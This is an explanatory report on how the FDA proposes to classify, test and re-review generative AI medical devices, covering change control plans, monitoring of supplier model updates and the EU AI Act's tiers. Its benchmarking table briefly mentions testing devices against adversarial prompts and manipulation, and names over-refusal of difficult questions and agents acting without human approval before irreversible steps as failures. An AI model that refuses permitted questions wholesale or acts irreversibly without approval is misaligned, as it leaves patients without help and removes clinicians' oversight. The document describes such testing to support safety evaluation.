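Conversations further complicate the placement. A user might ask a chatbot what causes tightness in the chest and get a list of a dozen possibilities, which is non-directive. Twenty minutes later, after she has mentioned her age and a heavy suitcase, it tells her that a strained muscle is the most likely explanation and usually improves with rest. The software has moved one step to the right on the grid without an update or a change to its label. The FDA would consider realistic conversations like this when assessing risk, so a maker would have to test its product to find out where it ends up. By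 contrast, under the IMDRF's 2014 scheme, the maker's description of the software was enough to categorize it.

The FDA is also considering who the user is. Arnold & Porter report that functions for patients may carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. They also report that the FDA raises a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field. The agency connects this to the exclusion for decision support in US law, which also depends on whether the user can review the basis for a recommendation. But the paper leaves that exclusion unchanged, and Covington complain that it doesn't help developers work out whether a function is a device.

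A program that tells too few people to seek urgent care will miss heart attacks, but one that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm. Making a product cautious is therefore not enough to place it low on the consequence axis.

### Testing software as if it were a clinician

A device's position on the grid would determine how much testing it needs. The FDA calls its proposed approach competency-based and models it on how medicine examines and credentials doctors. Examiners don't test medical students on every patient they might meet, so they sample a range of skills and then watch the candidate work. Since nobody can test a chatbot on everything a user might type, the equivalent for a device would be benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests outside the clinic, followed by confirmation in conditions closer to real care. Both steps would apply to the finished device as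 configured for users.

Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a maker would select according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Element | Examples of what the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | How quickly the device calls for help as a case gets worse, and whether it reassures people too readily |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift |
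| Calibration and deferral | False confidence when the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, and whether users come to trust the device too much |
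| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations |
| Performance across subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Competence as an agent | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

Refusing too often counts as a failure under the second element, so a device can't pass by declining every difficult question. Only the last element is about taking action, even though half of the horizontal axis is about action. Agents that carry out long sequences of steps are the least like anything the FDA has reviewed, and Arnold & Porter note that the agency asks separately whether these agents need additional oversight.

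The device maker would have to set its methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever grades the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The FDA is wary of public benchmarks because their questions may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become so easy that good models all score alike, or may not represent real patients.

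Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs during live care but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. Standardised patient interactions, with trained actors playing the patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
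5. A prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA also asks how large these evaluations should be, which affects what error rates they can rule out. If a device makes no dangerous errors in n independent cases, its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a maker needs about 3,000 cases with no dangerous errors. That's feasible with benchmark questions or old records but expensive with actors. The result only applies to cases like those in the sample.

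Whether a device seems to perform well also depends on what it is compared with. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. If the median clinician misses a diagnosis in 10% of cases and the panel misses it in 2%, a device that misses it in 8% does better than the clinician but much worse than the panel.

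One weakness of the analogy with doctors is that language models have less predictable gaps in their skills than people do. A medical exam works partly because human skills tend to go together, so a student who can explain kidney dosing can usually also understand a rephrased question. The robustness tests are meant to find the models' gaps, but examiners can't infer much about untested skills from a good score on the tested ones.

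### How the grid differs from the 2014 table

The two schemes use different terms, so translating between them takes some judgment. This is one reasonable translation of the IMDRF's nine cells, using several of the FDA's examples.

| Cell in the 2014 table | Category | Where the software goes on the FDA's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses, critical | IV | Splits up. Telling a doctor that a scan shows a stroke is information, and starting the clot-dissolving treatment is autonomous action |
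| Treats or diagnoses, serious | III | Splits up. A diagnosis of sleep apnoea is information, and a breathing machine that resets its own pressure takes action |
| Treats or diagnoses, non-serious | II | Splits up. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is advice, and prescribing antibiotics for strep is autonomous action |
| Drives management, critical | III | Mostly information that directs action, such as telling someone with chest pain to seek emergency care |
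| Drives management, serious | II | Divides between a heart disease risk score (non-directive) and telling the patient to start a drug because of it (directive) |
| Drives management, non-serious | I | Divides in the same way, usually with limited consequences |
| Informs management, critical | II | Non-directive if the software only lists options, but further right if it ranks them for a particular patient |
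| Informs management, serious | I | Mostly non-directive, such as a chart of a patient's readings |
| Informs management, non-serious | I | Lower left corner, such as a diary of mild allergy symptoms |

The biggest change is in the top row. The IMDRF's 2014 table had one level for software that treats or diagnoses, which the FDA spreads across the whole horizontal axis. Supervised action is a new level.

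The FDA's grid could also classify the chemotherapy program from the previous section differently. The EU's guidance treats the program as merely informing a doctor, but on the FDA's grid its specific, personalised ranking could count as directing action, with severe consequences if the ranking is wrong. If the US exclusion for decision support covers the program, though, its position on the grid won't matter.

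The vertical axis has changed in a less obvious way. The IMDRF considers how serious the patient's condition is, whereas the FDA considers what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The two usually agree, but they can differ. Many people would call acne non-serious, for example, but one drug for severe acne causes birth defects, so a program that recommends it to a pregnant patient could do serious harm. The FDA's version is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to apply because someone has to imagine the plausible errors first.

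In both schemes, a product's position doesn't depend on how often it is wrong, how many people use it or whether it can change. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a million people gets the same position as one that gives the same advice in a single clinic. Breadth of use doesn't affect position either, except that the IMDRF puts software covering several conditions in the highest category that any of them would receive. The FDA places functions one at a time, which suits a product with five functions better than a model with thousands of unlisted uses.

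The FDA addresses some of these properties elsewhere in its paper. Its tests for staying within scope are partly about breadth, and its ideas on monitoring and supplier updates are about change. But these apply after a product has been placed on the grid. Of the properties N81 describes, only autonomy has become a direct basis for sorting.

### What the commenters said

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded. Hospitals sent recommendations on 19 October, the last day for comments, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

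The most detailed criticism of the grid comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation. Its letter draws on feedback from device makers, health systems and foundation model developers, all of whom have a commercial interest in the rules, and doesn't separate their views. The Chamber supports using two axes but argues that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either one. It accepts the FDA's point that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but it wants criteria for what does, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

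This objection seems right. The IMDRF's 2014 examples show that even the people who write a scheme can apply it in surprising ways, and the FDA's terms are no more precise. For example, a program that drafts an order and sends it once a doctor clicks "approve" could count as supervised action or as information that directs action. The FDA has so far responded that directiveness lies on a continuum, which is true but doesn't help two reviewers reach the same answer. The agency has asked for feedback on how useful the framework is.

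The Chamber also warns that if a small difference in how a maker characterises its device leads to a large difference in requirements, makers will design around the line between categories instead of reducing the risk. Suppose autonomous prescribing required a prospective study costing $5 million and supervised prescribing did not. A company could avoid the study by adding an approval button, knowing that busy doctors will press it without reading, and patients would be hardly any safer.

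The Chamber wants requirements to scale smoothly with risk instead. This is hard to reconcile with its request for objective criteria, since a clear criterion usually draws a line somewhere. The FDA's continuum avoids a line between the two kinds of information, and its five forms of confirmation allow some gradation. But a maker either has to run a prospective study or doesn't, so at least one sharp line will probably remain. The agency could reduce the incentive to game that line by checking whether the doctors who press the button catch errors.

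The Chamber wants the grid to guide risk management and evidence, but not to become a new classification system or automatically trigger a particular route to market. The FDA hasn't proposed either. It has suggested scaling the evidence with risk, as the Chamber prefers, and has left open how the grid would relate to the existing classes.

The disagreement over patients is more substantial. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, and the Chamber objects to presuming this just because the user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change their medication immediately. The grid can already separate those two by how directive they are. But the Chamber also wants the consequence axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That would count the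 reviewer twice, because having a reviewer already moves a function to the left on the other axis. It also conflicts with the IMDRF's advice in N81 to categorise software before considering risk controls.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer to test particular tasks under defined conditions and record where the device is unreliable. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since the FDA would choose the benchmark elements according to the intended use, and several of them, such as dosing calculations, are specific tasks. The word would still be misleading if doctors or patients took a pass to mean that the device is as good as a clinician in general.

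Doctors' and hospitals' groups have focused more on responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because, they argue, the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The FDA partly agrees, since it expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device before sale, but it has left open how to divide later monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation, which is compatible with the FDA's grid and with most alternatives to it.

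MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing framework. In January 2025, Al-Faruque (2025) reported a disagreement about generative AI in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. The device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology argued that the agency needed to update its routes to market. In its paper, the FDA takes no position on whether it would need new powers.

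The providers' argument creates a problem for the grid that none of its criteria address. A function gets a lower tier if a clinician supervises it, because the clinician is supposed to catch the errors. If clinicians don't accept responsibility for catching them, or don't have the time, the regulator is lowering the tier because of a safeguard that may not exist.

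## Approving changes in advance

Regulators use rules separate from the IMDRF's table and the FDA's grid to decide when a change requires the maker to come back for another review.

### The default rule

In the United States, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval. Any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement, an application to amend the approval. The maker documents lesser changes in its own quality system and, if the device has premarket approval, includes them in a periodic report to the FDA.

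The default rule suits a catheter that its maker redesigns every few years, but it suits machine learning much less well, because a maker may want to retrain its model whenever it has more data. Suppose a company retrains every month and each review takes five months. By the time the FDA clears January's version, the company has trained five newer ones. It could save up its improvements and apply once a year, but patients would wait longer for each one. Software that learns during use can't follow the rule at all, because it may change between one patient and the next.

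The FDA proposed a way around this in a discussion paper in April 2019. As Healthcare Dive explains, AI devices on the market were locked, and the agency wanted to let their performance improve after release. A maker would describe its future changes in the original application, along with the tests each would have to pass. The FDA would review this description, which it called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), with the device. The maker could then carry out the changes without a new application.

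The FDA began authorising such plans before Congress legislated for them. Covington dates the first ones to 2020. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the device statute, under which a change needs no supplement or new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

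Section 515C also covers devices without AI. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for devices in general in August 2024, as RAPS reports in *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among the agency's priorities. AI devices already have their own final guidance, which the FDA issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

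### What a plan contains

The FDA's guidance on AI devices divides a plan into three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change and why, and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so a general plan to "improve the model" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will implement each change, and whether all users will get the same version.

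The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

1. Data management covers where new data will come from, whether it represents the intended patients, and who decides the right answer for each case. The maker has to keep test data away from the people developing the model, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
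2. Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a detected drift.
3. Performance evaluation covers the study design, the metrics and the acceptance criteria, which are the pass marks. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Without the first comparison, a series of small declines could pass one by one.
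4. Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how it monitors the device afterwards and whether it can go back to the old version.

The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it. To see why, suppose a company trains 20 new models, none better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the company might honestly believe it has found an improvement.

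In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually and then of all the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. For example, if a manufacturer lowers an alarm's threshold and adds support for a noisier sensor, nurses might get so many false alarms that they stop responding.

An authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, and the maker has to follow it exactly. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) recommends designing the protocol first, which seems sensible because the plan should include only changes the maker can test.

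### Which changes qualify

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. The first improves measured performance by retraining on the same kind of input. The second extends the device to new sources of input, such as another camera model. The third covers certain changes to the device's use, such as adapting it to a subgroup of the original patients for whom there was too little data before.

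Every change must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients more precisely. The FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective under most new indications.

The guidance includes hypothetical examples on each side of the line.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
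|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion program for primary care | Smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings program | Retraining at particular sites for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
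| Aid for shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children that the plan didn't mention |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | A new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

The changes in the last column fail for different reasons. The patient version of the skin program adds users and risks that the FDA never considered. The ultrasound claim concerns patients who were already within the device's indications, so the change might have qualified if the maker had listed it. The ventilator company did list its change, but it couldn't use the reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) it had promised. That problem may have been minor or serious, and the FDA wants to judge for itself.

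The intensive care example is the most relevant to general-purpose models. The maker retrains its model to improve sensitivity and finds that the model can now predict instability in advance. In the FDA's account, the maker needs a new application because it wants to add this ability to the device's indications. The example doesn't address a maker that notices the new ability and releases the model without claiming it. Medical regulators can usually tolerate that gap, since an unadvertised ability to predict instability probably won't hurt anyone, but an ability to break into computer networks could be harmful whether or not the developer claims it.

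The FDA also considers how risky the device is, so it may accept a change for one device and reject the same change for another. It doesn't publish a table linking device classes to permitted changes. It encourages makers of high-risk, life-sustaining and implantable devices to discuss their plans with the agency early.

### A worked plan

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which can deliver food into the lungs if they are in the airway. The software moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA uses letters in place of performance figures, so the numbers below are invented.

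Sensitivity here is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably consistent with the test result.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Original performance | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 90% |
| Listed changes | Retraining to raise sensitivity to at least 90%, and support for more X-ray machines that meet a minimum image quality |
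| How changes take effect | A person approves each release, all hospitals get the same version, and there are at most two releases a year |
| Test data for retraining | 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,600 with correctly placed ones, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists determine the right answers. Each attempt uses a new set |
| Limits for overall performance | Sensitivity of at least 90%, with the interval's lower end above 85%. Specificity with the interval's lower end above 87%. Neither figure more than 2 points below the last released version |
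| Limit for portable X-rays in intensive care | Sensitivity of at least 79%, compared with 84% for the original version |
| Limits for a new machine | The same lower ends as above, tested on 300 misplaced and 1,200 correctly placed tubes from that machine |
| After release | Updated labelling, monthly audits, and a return to the previous version if audited sensitivity falls below 85% |

**Retraining on new data.** The maker's first retrained model flags 368 of the 400 misplaced tubes (92%, with a lower confidence limit of about 89%). It leaves 1,424 of the 1,600 correctly placed tubes unflagged (89%, with a lower confidence limit of about 87.4%). The model passes every overall limit, but it flags only 76 of the 100 misplaced tubes on portable X-rays from intensive care, below the limit of 79. The maker records the failure and keeps the old version in use.

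It then adds more intensive care images to the training data, trains a second model and tests it on a new test set. This model flags 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes (91%), including 88 of the 100 on portable X-rays, and its specificity is again 89%. The maker can release this version without applying to the FDA.

The new version passes, but it raises more false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 tubes are misplaced, it finds about 18 of them instead of 17 and raises about 108 false alarms instead of 98. The maker would have argued in the impact assessment that finding one more misplaced tube is worth ten more false alarms.

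The subgroup limit is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on only 100 cases. If the model's true sensitivity on portable X-rays had fallen 10 points to 74%, it would still have about a 15% chance of flagging at least 79 of the 100. A plan can guard against harm to a small group only if the maker collects enough test cases from that group.

To add support for a new X-ray machine, the maker first checks that the machine's images meet the minimum quality. The software flags 270 of the 300 misplaced tubes (90%) and does not flag 1,080 of the 1,200 correctly placed ones (also 90%). The lower ends of the confidence intervals are about 86% and 88%, so the new machine passes. With only 100 misplaced tubes, the same 90% sensitivity would have had a lower end of about 83%, and the machine would have failed for lack of evidence.

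**A new disease.** The maker uses the same images to train the software to spot a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the software does this as accurately as it spots misplaced tubes. The FDA would still require a new application, because the agency reviewed the limits above for feeding tubes. Nobody has established that those limits are good enough for a collapsed lung, which can become an emergency within minutes.

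### Failed tests and departures from the plan

The FDA wants every protocol to state that the maker will record an unresolvable failure and not implement the change. A failure doesn't count as unresolvable if an investigation finds that its cause was unrelated to the plan, and the maker may then test again. Retesting makes sense if, say, a damaged disk corrupted the test images. But the maker conducts the investigation and has a commercial reason to find such a cause.

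If the maker can't or doesn't follow the plan, a significant change probably needs a new application. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and therefore unlawful to sell, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker also generally needs a new application to alter the plan. Otherwise it could relax a pass mark after seeing the results.

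Another rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. If a manufacturer uses a device with a plan as the predicate for a new device, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Under the plan, the FDA still expects the maker to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted and to keep it on file, but nobody at the agency reads it before release. If the maker later applies for a different change, the FDA wants a summary of the changes already made under the plan but doesn't intend to reconsider whether they were adequate.

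The agency therefore depends heavily on the maker's quality system. It must refuse a plan in an application for premarket approval if the company's manufacturing controls don't meet the rules, and it may refuse one in a 510(k) if poor compliance is likely to create a serious risk to health. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guidance Ditches ML* (2025) raises the question of whether the FDA would also reject a plan from a company with a record of poor design controls. It probably should, since a company that manages design changes badly is poorly suited to approve its own. The quality rules changed in February 2026, when the FDA adopted the international standard ISO 13485, according to AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026).

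The FDA recommends that makers disclose the plan to users in the device's labelling and, after an update, revise the labelling to describe the change and the device's current performance. Makers can withhold trade secrets. The agency also asks whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, but it doesn't require either.

### Automatic and local changes

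A plan can cover changes that software makes without human approval, including continuous learning. The FDA says that such plans are more complex but that it will consider them. It suggests that makers limit how far the device can change. For example, the maker of the feeding tube software might let the program adjust its alarm threshold between two tested values but not retrain the whole network.

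Boundaries of this kind let the maker test the software's possible changes in advance. If the software is acceptable at both ends of the range and at points in between, its exact position on a given day matters less. Such testing is much harder for a neural network that adjusts millions of parameters, because no one can list the versions it might become.

Plans can also cover local changes, where the device adapts to a particular hospital or patient. The maker has to say which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should reflect any site-specific changes.

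Sample size is a major obstacle to testing each hospital's version. Suppose a hospital has 50 X-rays of misplaced tubes to test its version on, and the software flags 45 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 79%. A maker with 100 hospitals could pool the results to check that local adaptation works on average, but it still wouldn't know which few hospitals had ended up with a bad version.

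### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

Other countries have adopted the same basic idea with different legal arrangements. Japan amended its device law so that, from 2020, the regulator could confirm change plans in advance under a system known as IDATEN. The maker then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for another approval, whereas an American maker with a 510(k) can simply document it.

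Health Canada finalised its guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025. A maker's licence application can include a plan covering changes that would otherwise require a licence amendment.

In October 2023, the UK's regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five guiding principles for such plans, including that a plan should be limited in scope and based on evidence. The principles are not law, but the UK regulator has proposed giving plans a legal footing as part of a wider reform of device rules. Outside medical device law, the EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider determined in advance.

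### Changes the maker didn't choose

In the worked plan, the maker decides when to retrain and on what data. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may control neither, and this is one of the main problems the FDA raises in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices.

According to Arnold & Porter, the paper's suggested ways of handling changes range from documentation in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, with change plans as one possible mechanism. The FDA hasn't said which approach would apply to which changes.

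Existing plans are a poor fit for a supplier's update. The device maker can't describe the modification because it doesn't know what the supplier will do next. It also can't set out the retraining practices or show that its test questions are absent from the supplier's training data. Hall Render says makers may also find changes to prompts and retrieval hard to specify in advance.

The device maker can specify the tests instead. A plan could allow any new version of the supplier's model, as long as the finished device passed a fixed set of tests. Innolitics has described PCCPs as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The FDA's current guidance leaves some room for this, since it says that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. But it also asks that the changes be specific and limited in number, and a plan that allowed any new version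 would meet neither condition.

Such a plan would rely entirely on the tests, which is a weakness when a new version can behave differently in ways nobody thought to test. The maker of the feeding tube software knows what kind of output the retrained model will produce. A new language model, however, might be better at calculating doses and also more willing to give advice outside the device's intended use.

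The maker also has to know that an update has happened. Covington reports that the FDA is asking about contractual arrangements and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates, or let the maker stay on a fixed version for as long as the supplier keeps it running. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

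Nightly tests detect large increases in error rates more reliably than small ones. Suppose a device normally makes errors in 2% of cases, and an update doubles this to 4%. If the maker tests 200 fresh cases a night and investigates whenever it finds 10 or more errors, it would have two or three false alarms a year. It would have about a 28% chance of catching the worse model on the first night and a 90% chance within a week. But if an update raised the rate of dangerous errors from 1 in 10,000 cases to 2 in 10,000, the nightly tests would almost never reveal the change, because even after the update such an error would appear on average only once every 25 nights.

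### Monitoring in return for uncertainty

The FDA describes several forms of monitoring after release. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks periodically and after each change, and compare the results with those from before release. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and the maker could watch for drift.

Repeated benchmarking requires few resources and allows a direct comparison between versions, but it measures only the capabilities that the maker chose at the start. If patients start asking a diabetes chatbot about chest pain, its scores on insulin questions will not reflect the change.

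Clinicians reading real conversations could notice this, but they can't read many of them. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one of those cases. The maker could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from conversations that mention chest pain or overdoses. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring. According to Hall Render, the agency acknowledges that those agents would need evaluation too.

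The more contentious idea is to accept greater uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring continues as the device changes and can reveal failures no one predicted. It also says the cost of studies can bankrupt companies before they have any revenue. The consultancy's clients would save money under the proposal, but it is right about the limits of studies before release, as the examples of retraining and drift have shown.

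The exchange exposes patients to possible errors while the monitoring collects evidence. By the rule from the previous section, a maker that sees no dangerous errors in n cases can rule out a rate above about 3/n. Suppose the FDA accepted 1,000 test cases instead of 10,000, and doctors used the device 100,000 times before the first monitoring report. If the test found no dangerous errors, that result would be consistent with up to about 300 of them in that period, compared with about 30 if the larger test had found none.

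The trade is therefore more attractive when errors are quick to detect and easy to reverse, and when the maker releases the device gradually. If the maker allowed only 5,000 uses before the first report, instead of 100,000, the worst case under the smaller test would be 15 errors. The trade is much less attractive for a device that starts treatment by itself, or one whose mistakes show up years later as missed cancers.

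Approving changes in advance also requires someone to monitor the device. The paper makes this mainly the manufacturer's responsibility, according to MedTech Dive. Kayla Cristales, a Haynes Boone lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. The American Hospital Association had already told the agency that there were gaps in monitoring after deployment, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk Based Oversight AI Enabled Medical Devices*.

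Lenz also says that the ideas about monitoring may require new legal powers and that the quality rules may need updating to cover drift. The FDA has said in earlier guidance that data collected after release could resolve some uncertainty about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also finds no account of how a maker should derive acceptance criteria for a device with varied outputs.

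That last objection affects the rest of the scheme. The maker can rerun a benchmark each month to see whether performance has changed, but can't judge whether the change matters until someone has decided what level of performance is unacceptable. This was fairly easy in the worked plan, because a tube is either in the right place or it isn't. For a conversation about chest pain, the maker would have to decide how to score an answer that gives the right advice in a confusing way, and then how many such answers to tolerate.

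The legal doubt is harder to assess because the FDA has left the question open. Section 515C lets the agency attach performance and notification requirements to a maker's authorised plan. What the FDA could require of a device that drifts without any change by its maker is less clear. The FDA began authorising change plans before Congress legislated for them, so it might again start with individual products. A company that entered the market early by promising to monitor its device could then dispute how much of that promise the FDA can enforce.

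### Confidential files from model developers

The FDA proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to deal with what device makers don't know about their suppliers' models. Master files already exist for other components. A supplier sends confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker can refer to the file in its application with the supplier's permission. The FDA can then examine the component without the supplier revealing its secrets to customers.

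According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for subgroups. It could also include the developer's commitments about updates. One file could serve many applications, so the FDA would not have to review the same model again for each device.

A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the burden of proof would stay with the device maker. The FDA might learn from the file that a model handles some drug names badly, but the device maker would have no right to see that information. The agency could ask the device maker for more tests, but it might be unable to explain why.

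The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", a phrase Innolitics quotes from the paper. A developer that sells a model to thousands of businesses may earn little from the few that make medical devices. Preparing a file costs money, and a detailed account of the training data could be awkward if it came out in a lawsuit. Committing to advance notice of updates would also limit how quickly the developer could change its main product.

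Innolitics thinks competition could supply the incentive, because a developer with a good file would make its customers' devices easier to authorise. This seems plausible where several models are about equally suitable. Competition is less likely to motivate a developer whose model is clearly better than the alternatives, since device makers would want to use that model anyway.

A voluntary file also does little about updates unless the developer keeps it current. Suppose a developer files a description of version 5 of its model, then releases version 6 three months later without updating the file. Every device that relied on the file now runs on a version that the FDA has no description of. The agency can act against the manufacturers of those devices, but the developer isn't one of them, and the manufacturers may not have known that it changed the model.

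## How general-purpose models are sorted and re-reviewed now

Medical device law mostly doesn't regulate the developers of general-purpose models, so the FDA can only invite them to file documents. Newer laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to these developers directly, and rely heavily on how much computation went into training a model. The largest developers also have their own rules for deciding how carefully to handle each model, for which they try to measure what it can do.

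### The EU's tiers for systems and models

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as summarised in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Medical device regulation similarly distinguishes the finished device from the model inside it, but the EU AI Act has tiers for both systems and models.

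A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent assessment under product law. Medical software in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, so its class under Rule 11 usually decides its tier under the AI Act as well. Second, it can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or policing. The list has exemptions, for example for narrow procedural tasks.

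Both routes depend on the intended purpose stated by the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, much like a device manufacturer. Autonomy does not put a system in the high-risk tier, so an agent that books travel and makes payments by itself could fall outside it, even though a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

The Act places a general-purpose model in the stricter tier, called systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

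All providers of general-purpose models must document their models and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also test them (including with adversarial attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

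6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be just over it. The two models would probably be about equally dangerous, but a fixed number has to separate some pairs like this. A more serious problem is that the definition moves as the best models improve, while the number stays the same until the Commission amends it.

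The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which fall into the three types of features described in the first section.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Sort of feature |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Proxy |
| Quality or size of the training data | Proxy |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Proxy |
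| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Property of the system |
| Benchmark results, range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Properties of the system |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users | Property of the use |
| Number of registered end users | Property of the use |

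Annex XIII directly covers several things that the medical schemes leave out when they classify a product, including the number of users, autonomy and breadth. But it doesn't specify how to weight its criteria, so two officials could reach different conclusions about the same model. It also has no equivalent of the patient's condition, because a general-purpose model has no stated purpose.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) see that last point as a reason not to regulate at the level of the model. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen tenants, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A single rule for all of them would have to rely on technical quantities such as compute and size, which are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and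 effects instead.

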